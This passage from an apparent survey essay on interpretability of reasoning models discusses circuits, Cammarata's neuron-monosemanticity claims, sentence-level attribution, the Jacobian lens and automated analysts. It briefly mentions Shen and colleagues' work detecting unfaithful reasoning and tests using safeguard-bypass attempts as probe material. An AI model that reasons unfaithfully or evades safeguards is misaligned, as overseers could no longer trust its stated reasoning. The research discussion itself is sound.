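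*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that when researchers judge interpretability by the same task score as methods that never look inside the model, research that improves understanding without raising the score is dropped. This is a real risk for circuits, because nobody would have chosen the Mary-and-John task for its usefulness. But Nanda and colleagues allow proxy tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting what an intervention will do, and much of the best evidence for circuits already has this form.

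Nick Cammarata, who worked with Chris Olah on *Zoom In* and is now at Goodfire, makes the most optimistic case. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was largely a misreading. *Zoom In* had shown an image network apparently spreading a car feature over several dog neurons, which became an early example of superposition. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and he attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation.

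In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate separately counts the two directions in which a neuron can respond. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and calls the essay's thesis a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

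If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons and avoid the errors of a substitute model, which would address two of Nanda and colleagues' complaints. Studying neurons directly would do little to solve the problems with matched prompts, sampled text and steps that the model can replace, because those problems remain even when every part is easy to interpret.

### Coarser units and automated analysts

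Using sentences as the units is one way to make long traces manageable. A text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs of token positions, but if it has 400 sentences, it has only 79,800 sentence pairs. *Thought Anchors* shows that sentence-level analysis can reveal structure. Its finding that planning sentences matter more than calculations also held in a second distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

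The drawback of analyzing sentences is that a sentence is not a part of the network. Combining sentence-level and circuit-level analysis seems more promising, using resampling to find a few influential sentences and circuit methods to study those. Shen and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence graphs are a step in this direction, although their goal was to detect unfaithful reasoning rather than explain it.

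Other methods read out what the model represents at each point, without tracing the connections between points. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses average derivatives to translate activations in the middle of a network into concepts. Some positions contribute noisy derivatives that distort the average. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group, and combines the averages in a way that mostly discards the noisy ones. In their tests, it showed the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

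The lens is a single linear map per layer, so applying it to a long trace takes little compute, and the amount grows only linearly with the number of tokens. It outputs a list of concepts but doesn't show what mechanism produced them or whether the model used them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

AI agents could reduce the labour further. Cammarata proposes having them run very large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. The results so far concern individual neurons and short prompts, such as Goodfire's automatic descriptions of neurons and Patel and colleagues' labelled graphs. Nobody has yet used such agents to work out a circuit for a long chain of reasoning, and they would face the same questions about what to compare and what to measure.

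They would also need a way to test their explanations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It proposes running this test on unusual material, such as nonsense text, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and random environments whose rules the model must infer from a list of observations. The random environments are closest to long reasoning, because the model has to work out the pattern from the text it is given.
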